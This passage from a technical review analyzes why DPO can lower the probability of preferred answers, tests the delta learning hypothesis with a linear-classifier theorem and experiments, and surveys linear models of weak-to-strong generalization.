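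The theory led to the odd recommendation to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely. Ren and Sutherland tried this on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before DPO, the model fine-tuned on both sets of answers had a win rate of 47% against a model trained in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, the win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The probability of the most likely tokens also grew more slowly, as predicted. However, the extra fine-tuning data may have helped in other ways.

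Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same fixed-feature model to study a method that computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point. They calculated that a shift with the same sign as the learning rate would reduce squeezing. In tests on GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method made preferred answers more likely, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected answers and stopped the model's most confident answers from becoming more likely. Both tests matched the predicted direction, but the theory analyzes the upward push on preferred answers and the downward push on rejected ones separately, so it doesn't account for their cancellation either.

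### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies of DPO: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected answers, degradation into merely suppressing them, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the data. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

(∂L/∂π₋) / (∂L/∂π₊) = −π₊ / π₋.

If the preferred answer has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 0.4%, the gradient for the rejected answer is 100 times as large. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops steering the preferred answer's probability, which then falls along with the rejected answer's because the two answers share many tokens.

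This argument is weaker than it looks, because the imbalance depends on which variable the gradients are taken with respect to. The two gradients are always equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities. The fall in the preferred answer's probability comes from the assumption about shared tokens, which isn't part of the gradient calculation. Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients with respect to the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced too. A more relevant difference is that probabilities must sum to one and rewards needn't.

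Yan and colleagues' toy model is a small neural network with 4 prompts and 10 answers, two of which never appear in the preference data. Over 500 passes through the data, the preferred answers first become more likely and then less likely, while the two unseen answers become more likely. Yan and colleagues say the toy model exaggerates the effect, since real training uses each preference pair only a few times.

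The toy model also suggests that DPO works best when the model being trained has written both the preferred and the rejected answer. To test this, two Baichuan2 models were trained on mathematics, using answers from the model or from outside sources. The table gives the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | 13B model | 33B model |
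|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| The model | The model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | The model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| The model | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The model's own answers gave the best results at both sizes. The rest of the pattern holds only for the smaller model, because the larger one did second best with two outside answers.

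### Where the three accounts disagree

| | Razin and colleagues | Ren and Sutherland | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred answer falls when | the pair has similar embeddings | the rejected answer is already unlikely | training has nearly eliminated the rejected answer |
| The probability goes to | answers aligned with the difference between the pair | the answers the model finds likeliest | answers outside the data |
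| Using the model's own answers | can do harm if the pairs are alike | should help | should help |

The one-token test supports the embedding account. "No" and "Never" follow the same text, so the fixed-feature model predicts that "No" will become more likely. The two answers also share no tokens, so Yan and colleagues' explanation for the fall does not apply.

Ren and Sutherland have the better evidence on where the probability goes in ordinary DPO runs, because they measured its concentration on the most likely tokens. The toy model in *3D-Properties* has only two unseen answers, so it can hardly show whether probability spreads out or concentrates. Razin and colleagues' theory identifies which tokens gain probability when answers are one token long, but they concede that it's difficult to describe which longer answers will gain.

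Using the models' own answers helped in mathematics but did harm in the refusal experiment. The similarity of the two answers in each pair could explain the difference. For the mathematics pairs, GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight answers, and Yan and colleagues dropped prompts whose answers were uniformly good or bad. In most of the refusal pairs, both answers were refusals. A direct test would vary how similar the paired answers are while keeping their source fixed.

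*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes another possible explanation, that preferred answers lose probability because DPO does not normalize its implicit reward over answers outside the data. It also finds that the fall is concentrated on outlier tokens.

### A simplified model of sampling quality

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for how one gradient step changes an answer's probability. An answer becomes more likely if its true win rate against its competitors in the data is higher than the win rate the current model implies. At the start of training, the implied rate is 50% for every answer, so any answer that wins more than half of its comparisons should become more likely.

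If each answer appears in only one pair, the preferred answer wins all its comparisons, so the rule implies that its probability can never fall. In an experiment with a single pair, the preferred answer did become more likely. But after one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues attribute this to semantic correlations between answers, which the rule ignores. The drop after one step also shows that displacement can happen early in training, whereas in Yan and colleagues' toy model it happens only late.

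To study data quality without such correlations, they turned to a linear-Gaussian model. The prompt is a vector x, the answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean w·x, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the ideal answer w\*·x. If each round of online DPO finds the exact optimum and the data cover all possible answers, the error in w after t rounds is

β / (β + 2tσ₀²)

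times its initial value, where σ₀² is the initial variance. With β = 0.1 and σ₀ = 1, the error falls to 4.8% after one round and 0.5% after ten.

In the model, making one answer in each pair the best of several samples makes the data more informative far from the ideal, by an amount that grows with the square of the error. But close to the ideal, such a pair carries at most three quarters as much information as an ordinary one.

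In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, replacing the preferred answers with the best of the model's own samples gave a win rate of 52.7% against plain DPO, and a second round raised it to 58.6%. These results are consistent with the general idea, but the experiment didn't test for the predicted loss of information near the ideal.

The linear-Gaussian model can produce likelihood displacement because all the answers to a prompt depend on the same mean. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, the preferred answer is 1 and the rejected answer is 2. A gradient step on this pair lowers the mean, moving it away from both answers. If the mean falls to −0.5, the probability density of the preferred answer drops by 46% and that of the rejected answer by 68%. With many pairs on both sides of the mean, these movements partly cancel, so the model can still converge on the ideal.

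### Why the gradient gave a warning that the optimum did not

The exact solution of the RLHF objective allows some preferred answers to become less likely. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The middle answer is preferred to the worst one, yet its probability falls from 33% to 11%. At the optimum, every answer that gains probability has a higher reward than every answer that loses it, so this displacement is always benign.

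That conclusion requires comparisons that link all the answers. In the one-token test, no comparison included "Yes", so the theorem doesn't determine which policy training will reach. The gradient calculation uses the model's actual embeddings and an actual pair to predict only the direction of the next change, so it doesn't require unlimited data or a policy class that contains the ideal solution.

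The main weakness of a single-step gradient calculation is that real training takes many steps. Razin and colleagues computed the CHES score once, before training, and no theorem guarantees that the ranking will still hold at the end of a run. In Yan and colleagues' toy model, the probability of the preferred answers rises before it falls, so a calculation at the first step would predict the wrong eventual direction.

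The simplified models also differ from real networks in how they treat features. Real embeddings come from a shared network, so changing the embedding of one text also changes those of others. Models that optimize each embedding independently omit this effect. Models with fixed features omit all changes to embeddings, including the change that drives the one-token result. Ren and Sutherland's broader analysis allows features to change, but assumes that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays fairly stable.

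The theories also assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that this cancels the factor β that multiplies the DPO gradient, unless β is below a threshold that depends on the model and the stage of training. The division also changes the direction of the step, because parameters with small gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. With Adam, comparing g₊·g₋ with ‖g₊‖² is therefore not an exact test of whether the preferred answer's probability will fall, even for a very small step.

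## A linear classifier with Gaussian inputs and learning from pairs of weak answers

A DPO step follows the difference between two gradients, so it might improve a model even if both answers in the pair are worse than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this often happens. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers.

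The hypothesis is that preference training on some natural preference pairs can improve a model beyond the quality of the preferred answer, even when that answer is no better than what the model can already write and supervised fine-tuning on it is therefore useless or harmful. One clear case would establish this, but developers also need to know when it holds. Geng and colleagues proved a theorem that addresses this question for a linear classifier.

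### Experiments with weak answers

The team first removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

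The next experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which the team could control exactly. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Supervised, on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Supervised, on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
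| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The reversed pairs and the pairs with no difference show that DPO has no general tendency to add headings. The figure of 81 also shows that the pairs taught the model to add more headings but not when to stop. In one example, the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Supervised training on nine sections also overshot its examples, so overshooting isn't unique to preference pairs.

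Geng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B, so none of the preferred answers could be better than what the model already produced. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, and supervised training on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, as the hypothesis predicts.

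### Replacing a much stronger set of teachers

The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised stage of an openly documented model. The original recipe for its preference data used answers from models with at least 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o chose among them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took all the preferred answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from the next smaller model in the same family, without using a judge to check the labels. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks.

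| Source of the pairs | Preferred model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | | 63.0 |

The score of 63.4 is the best of five random seeds after a search over training settings, so its lead of 0.4 points over the original data means little. Matching the original data with pairs of weak answers is still remarkable. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it agreed 80.5% of the time with the rule that the larger model's answer is better. Training on its labels gave a score of 62.9. The same recipe raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original data.

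However, Qwen 2.5 3B isn't weaker than the student, Tülu. Its average is slightly higher, and it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with Tülu's 31.2. The other two pairs are better evidence for learning from weak answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below Tülu on average, but its answers still produced a gain of 2.1 points.

### The theorem

Geng and colleagues' linear classifier gives each input one of two labels. An input x is a list of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and its correct label is 1 if θ\*·x is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where θ\* is a fixed direction of length one. A model with parameters θ labels inputs by the sign of θ·x. Because the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the model's error rate is simply its angle to θ\* divided by 180 degrees. With α for the cosine of that angle,

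accuracy = 1 − arccos(α) / π.

A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy, and a cosine of 0 means guessing.

The student starts at θ₀ with cosine α₀. Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every input, and the student learns to prefer the labels from θ_c, whose cosine α_c is larger than θ_r's cosine α_r. The loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the preferred one, so inputs where the teachers agree have no effect. Where they disagree, the update is x if the stronger teacher chose 1 and −x if it chose 0.

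To find the average update, consider one teacher and add up the inputs that it labels 1. Along the teacher's own direction these inputs are all positive, and they contribute 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, on average. In every perpendicular direction they cancel. Subtracting the weaker teacher's average from the stronger one's shows that the student moves along

v = θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖.

The part of v that lies along θ\* is α_c − α_r, which is positive however weak the teachers are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. Let e₀ and e_v be the parts of the student's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ\*. A small step improves the student exactly when

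κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · ⟨e₀, e_v⟩ > 0.

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second is positive when the step adds to errors the student already makes.

In high dimensions the second term is usually close to zero, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d. Teachers with random errors will therefore seldom make the student's mistakes worse. If κ is positive, the dimension is large enough and training stops at a suitable time, then with high probability the student's cosine increases by at least order κ². For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random pairs of teachers satisfy the condition once d exceeds 2,000.

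### A student with 80% accuracy

Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3. Their accuracies are about 80%, 67% and 60%. Training on the better teacher's labels alone would eventually pull the student down towards 67%. For preference training with unrelated errors, the condition gives

κ = (0.5 − 0.3) · (1 − 0.64) = 0.2 · 0.36 = 0.072,

so the first steps help. They would do harm if the inner product ⟨e₀, e_v⟩ were above 0.072 / 0.8 = 0.09. If the teachers' errors are independent random directions, this happens for about one pair in eight when d is 100 and for roughly one in 10,000 when d is 1,000.

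The improvement is tiny, though, because the student also learns the teachers' errors as training continues. If those errors are unrelated, the student's cosine with the truth peaks at 0.802, which adds a tenth of a percentage point to its accuracy. If training runs about twice as long as it takes to reach this peak, the gain disappears. In the limit, the student points along v, whose cosine with the truth is only 0.15, and its accuracy is 55%, lower than either teacher's. Someone who analyzed only this limit would therefore conclude that learning from these pairs is harmful.

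There is some evidence that language models have such a peak. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from part of their dataset than from all of it. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of open models, also describes early stopping as important for preference training. But ordinary overfitting would also be a reason to stop early.

### Whether the teachers' errors are independent

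The claim that most pairs of teachers will help depends on random errors, but real language models don't make errors at random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, those that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more often. Models from different developers also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

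Errors that the two teachers share help in the linear model because they cancel when one teacher's direction is subtracted from the other's. If the teachers in the example err in exactly the same direction, unrelated to the student's errors, the student can reach a cosine of 0.935 and an accuracy of 88.5%, a gain of nine points. The overlap has to be very close for a gain this large, since a cosine of 0.9 between the teachers' errors allows an accuracy of only 80.4%. Taking both answers from one model family may therefore work better than the theory implies when it assumes independent errors.

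Errors that the student shares with the teachers can help or harm training. If the student's errors have a cosine of 0.5 with those of each teacher, κ rises to 0.093, because the weaker teacher has more of the shared error and training moves the student away from it. If the cosine is 0.75 with the stronger teacher and still 0.5 with the weaker one, κ is negative and training makes the student worse. This second case is a real concern because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across developers and architectures. A strong student's errors may therefore be more similar to those of the stronger teacher.

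The experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers is an extreme case because the student and the stronger teacher are the same model. If its cosine is 0.8, the weaker teacher's is 0.5, and their errors are unrelated, then κ is −0.18 and preferring its own labels would make the student worse. With these cosines, the student improves only if the cosine between its errors and the weaker teacher's is above about 0.43. The two Llama models come from the same family, so their errors may well overlap that much, which would reconcile the theory with the small gain Geng and colleagues measured. But they didn't measure the overlap, so the condition remains untested in language models. One could test it by comparing a student's mistakes with those of several possible teachers and predicting which pairs will fail.

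The even spread of the inputs also matters. If inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the student moves furthest along those directions. The weaker teacher may be more accurate there, and then the stronger teacher's higher overall accuracy no longer guarantees that the first term of κ is positive.

### Size of the difference and cases of harm

The theory came after the main observations. An earlier workshop abstract, also titled *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, presents the hypothesis and experiments but mentions no theorem. The theorem therefore explains why weak pairs can help, but it did not predict that they would.

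Geng and colleagues compared the theory with more detailed experiments. They paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways, and always marked the larger model's answers as preferred. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's score after DPO rose as the difference in average rating between the paired models increased to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, which may explain why much weaker answers could match it.

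The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, since κ grows with the difference between the teachers, but it doesn't predict the plateau. When the errors are unrelated, the best possible gain in the linear model grows roughly with the square of the difference. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that training a language model is more complex than logistic regression.

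The absolute quality of the answers also mattered, although the useful signal depends only on the difference between the teachers. Pairs whose preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than their difference in rating would suggest. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further added little. Supervised training, by contrast, helped only when the examples came from a model stronger than the student.

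Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse. Both answers in these pairs became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's. The linear classifier can't reproduce the displacement because it has only two labels, so one must become more likely whenever the other becomes less likely. A negative κ could also account for the harm, since a small difference leaves less room for shared errors, but the theory gives no reason to avoid the strongest teachers in particular.

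Quality also has more than one dimension. Training Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B lowered its average resistance to jailbreak prompts from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one, so the preferred answers came from the worse model on this measure. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B is more resistant than the 1B model, yet training on that pair still lowered Tülu's resistance to 82.0%. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1%, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets are partly responsible.

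### Later tests and uses

*Olmo 3* applied delta learning to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using answers from Qwen3 32B as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. Further supervised training on the preferred answers lowered the model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO instead raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Reinforcement learning after DPO reached 74.1, compared with 71.9 without the DPO stage, although each of these figures comes from one run. This confirms that training on the contrast between two answers can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answer makes it worse. The experiment doesn't test learning from weak answers, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

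How well the data work depends on the network. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused them for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Plain DPO made the model less accurate. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the parts.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested weaker teachers on mathematical reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to prefer answers from s1-7B over those from s1-3B, without checking whether any answer was correct. Supervised training on the s1-7B answers lowered the model's scores, but DPO on the pairs raised them about as much as DPO on verified answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. When the team kept s1-3B as the rejected model and took the preferred answers from increasingly strong models, scores in science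 and programming rose steadily, while scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed. The team suggests that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much. The factor 1 − α₀² in the theorem similarly reduces the gain for a student that is already good.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the linear classifier. They took all the answers from one model and varied only which of them were correct. The student's average in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct answers were preferred to incorrect ones, but it also rose slightly when the preference was reversed. In the linear model, preferring wrong labels to right ones moves the student away from the truth. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student learns from both the quality of the reasoning and the final result. They had no control pairs of equal quality, so a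 general effect of DPO could also have contributed.

The most negative results come from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with a dataset for OLMo 2 1B in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from one larger and one smaller model, and trained six other models on each version. The judged data raised the average score of each of the six by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B improved three models and made three worse. For OLMo 2 1B itself, the judged data added 4.8 points, whereas data from five different pairs of generators changed the score by −0.9 to +0.7 points.

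Curci and colleagues blame differences in style between the two generators. Suppose that the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%. If the answers are otherwise independent, someone who looks only at bullet points can pick the preferred answer with an accuracy of

½ + ½ · |0.8 − 0.3| = 75%.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure, so the shortcut would remain even with unlimited data. In a test on answers to grade-school math problems, a simple classifier using only eleven formatting features ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and every time for another.

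In the linear model, a difference in style would be part of e_v. It can reduce the student's gain even if it is unrelated to the student's existing errors, because unrelated errors already limit the gain to a tenth of a point in the example above. A style that the two teachers don't share also can't cancel out.

To test the explanation, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. For three of four students, the average gain was larger than with single pairs. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The gain remained well below that from the judged data in every case. The team didn't alter the style features directly, so the larger gains could also come from the new generators or the better ranking. Most of the preferred answers came from models larger than the student, so this mainly tests model size as a label.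 The most direct test of Geng and colleagues' claim would keep both generators weaker than the student and rewrite their answers in a common style.

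## Linear models of a strong student trained by a weak teacher

The linear classifier in Geng and colleagues' theorem learns from the contrast between two weak answers. In a simpler arrangement, a strong student learns to reproduce the labels of one weak teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that such a student can outperform its teacher, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. In one case, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed nearly 20% better than that model on language tasks, according to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). Burns and colleagues proposed the experiment as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

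EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes the setup. A small pretrained model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. A second copy of the larger model learns from the correct labels, and its performance serves as a ceiling. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

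PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered 0%.

### Why disagreement can equal the gain

Training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, so it is surprising that the student can end up more accurate than the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explain this geometrically in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that the two models differ mainly in the quality of their internal features, and they use mean squared error.

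Suppose that x follows a standard normal distribution and the correct answer is 2x. The teacher's labels are 1.7x + 0.4c, where c = (x² − 1)/√2 is a curve that has an average square of 1 and no correlation with x. The student can represent only straight lines through the origin. With unlimited data, it learns 1.7x, because no straight line captures any part of the curve. The average squares are then

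- 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 for the teacher's error,
- 0.4² = 0.16 for the disagreement between student and teacher, and
- 0.3² = 0.09 for the student's error.

The correct function, the teacher and the student are the corners of a triangle with sides of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The right angle is at the student, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

teacher's error = student's error + disagreement.

The gain therefore equals the disagreement, which anyone can measure without knowing the correct answers. The student has recovered 64% of the gap in squared error, since the best it could do here is zero error.

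The argument depends on unlimited data, exact optimization and two further conditions. One is that the functions available to the student form a convex set, which includes every weighted average of any two of its members. The angle at the student is then at least 90 degrees, so the gain is at least as large as the disagreement. Linear functions of fixed features meet this condition, but whole networks generally don't. Without convexity, the student can do worse than its teacher. For example, if the student can represent only the constants 0 and 1, the correct answer is 1 and the teacher's label is 0.4, the student chooses 0 because it is closer to the label. Its squared error is then 1, compared with the teacher's 0.36.

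The other condition for disagreement to be a sign of improvement is realizability, which means that the student's features can express the correct answer. If the correct answer in the first example were 2x + 0.4c, the teacher's error would be 0.09 and the student, still at 1.7x, would have an error of 0.25. The disagreement would still be 0.16, but it would now be the amount by which the student is worse than the teacher.

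*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by studying students that are weighted averages of k strong models. This adds an error term that disappears as k grows, but developers normally train a single model.

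Charikar and colleagues present their theorem as a precise version of an earlier finding by Burns and colleagues that the gain grows with the disagreement between student and teacher. Burns and colleagues also found that the student improved when they added loss terms that made it agree less with its teacher. Their experiments used classification, so they support the direction of the result but don't test the equality for squared error.

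### Errors that the student can express

Disagreement can be measured only after the student has been trained, but Xue and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the outcome from the two models' features. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function of fixed features, with a penalty on large weights. They call a feature direction principal if a finite sample represents it accurately, and they assume that the remaining directions are weak or resemble random noise.

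Let y be the list of correct labels for n examples. The matrix P_w keeps the part of any list of labels that the teacher can express with its principal features, and P_s does the same for the student. With I for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the average squared difference between the student and its ceiling is approximately

‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n.

(I − P_w) leaves the part of the labels that the teacher can't learn, which causes its errors. P_s then keeps the part of those errors that the student can express and therefore copies. In the straight-line example, the student copied the missing 0.3x and ignored the curve. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the formula gives the student's own error.

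Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a linear-Gaussian model in which the label y has variance 1. The teacher's input is a mixture of y and noise, with y accounting for 60% of the variance, so its best prediction is 0.6y plus noise with variance 0.24. The student's input is y and a very large number of weak, random features. The student learns 0.6y from the teacher's labels. The teacher's error is 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.4, while the student's is 0.4² = 0.16.

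The random features let the student match the teacher's labels almost perfectly on the training examples, including the mistakes, but what the student learns through these features has almost no influence on new inputs. This is known as benign overfitting. The disagreement between student and teacher is close to zero on the training examples and 0.24 on new ones, so a researcher who measured it on the training data would wrongly predict no gain.

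### The overlap measure in trained models

To make predictions without labels, Xue and colleagues removed y from the formula and computed the norm of P_s(I − P_w). The norm measures the overlap between what the teacher can't learn and what the student can, for the worst possible pattern of labels. They tested it in three settings, each with one student and many teachers.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Part trained |
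|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | three chemical properties | output layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 similar models | two sets of moral judgements | output layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | whole network |

In all three experiments, the team reports a strong rank correlation between the overlap and the student's error. The Qwen experiment is the most demanding test because training the whole network changes the features that the theory treats as fixed. Even so, the correlation in that experiment was about 0.6 or higher on all three tasks, whatever settings the team used to compute the overlap.

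The main results for Qwen look better than that because Xue and colleagues tried up to 98 combinations of settings for each task and reported the best. Choosing the best combination requires the correct labels, to measure the students' errors, so 0.6 is a safer guide to how well a forecast without labels would work. For Qwen, the overlap also predicted errors less well when the team computed it from the last layer alone instead of from activations throughout the network. For the text-embedding models, some settings gave noticeably lower correlations, though most were still positive.

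The overlap predicted the student's error better than the teacher's size did. Among the smaller teachers of Qwen, size had little relation to the error, while the overlap still correlated closely with it. Some of the smallest molecular transformers were better teachers than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer.

The theory preceded these experiments and correctly predicted which teachers would produce better students, but not the size of the errors. The correlations also concern the student's error rather than its gain over the teacher, and under almost any theory a more accurate teacher should produce a more accurate student. A sharper test would compare equally accurate teachers that differ in their overlap with the student.

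### Random features and the quadratic improvement

A student that can express all of its teacher's errors may still avoid them if its training stops early. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied this in two-layer random-feature networks, where the first layer is random and frozen and training changes only the output weights. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from its narrow width. The student is much wider and learns from the teacher's labels, with its output weights starting at zero.

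The student learns different components of the teacher's labels at different rates. After time t, an infinitely wide student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with rate ψ. At t = 5, this is 99% for a rate of 1 and 5% for a rate of 0.01. If the correct function lies in the fast components and most of the teacher's errors lie in the slow ones, a student that stops training after learning the fast components but before learning the slow ones learns the function and few of the errors. If it trains indefinitely, it reproduces the teacher exactly, including the errors.

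Suppose the correct function f is scaled so that its average square is 1, and the teacher's squared error is ε. The teacher is the best approximation its features allow, so its error is orthogonal to its output. The average square of its output and the average product of its output with f are therefore both 1 − ε. This means the teacher's labels consist of (1 − ε)f plus a part orthogonal to f. A student that learns only the first part misses εf, so its squared error is ε². A teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, which would recover 90% of the gap between the teacher and a perfect model. The errors in Xue and colleagues' example, 0.4 and 0.16, follow the same rule.

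Medvedev and colleagues proved that no student in their setup can do better than this square. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that a student can achieve it, up to a constant factor. In that paper, the inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the correct function is a spherical harmonic, a wave-like pattern whose degree measures its complexity. For a pattern of degree two and a teacher with d³ neurons, the teacher's error shrinks in proportion to 1/d and the student's in proportion to 1/d².

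This result relies on a Gaussian assumption. Oliveira and Paquette derived their formulas for features with normally distributed coordinates and assume, without proof, that the formulas also hold for networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Simulations in 8 to 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

The quadratic rate can fail even within the model. Suppose the correct function also has a small component of degree four, which a teacher with d³ neurons can't represent. If this component's share of the function is proportional to 1/d, the student can improve on the teacher only by a constant factor, no matter when its training stops. In another example, the teacher can learn both components, but training must stop at different times for the student to learn each one well. At the best compromise between these times, the student's error scales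 as the teacher's error to the power of 5/3.

### When the student improves the scaling law

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, dropped the assumption that the teacher has unlimited data. Their teacher learns from n noisy labels, and both models use a penalty on large weights instead of early stopping. They asked whether the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as n grows.

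Whether a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as data grows depends on how well the teacher was tuned. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, the teacher fits the noise, and a suitable student can always improve the rate. In one case covered by the formulas, the teacher's error falls as n^(−0.2) and the best student's as n^(−2/3), so 100 times as much data makes the teacher's error 2.5 times smaller and the student's about 22 times smaller. The student can reach the best possible rate even when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. But if the teacher is already optimally tuned, no student can improve the rate.

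*W2S*, a set of lecture slides by Lei, separates two explanations for weak-to-strong generalization. The student may know things that the teacher doesn't, or it may use its knowledge more efficiently during fine-tuning. In Wu and colleagues' theory, a student can correct an overfitted teacher without extra knowledge. It succeeds because it is effectively the simpler model, with a stronger penalty or fewer features, which is not what people usually mean by a strong model. A wider student can also improve on a teacher whose errors come mainly from its limited features, but under narrower conditions.

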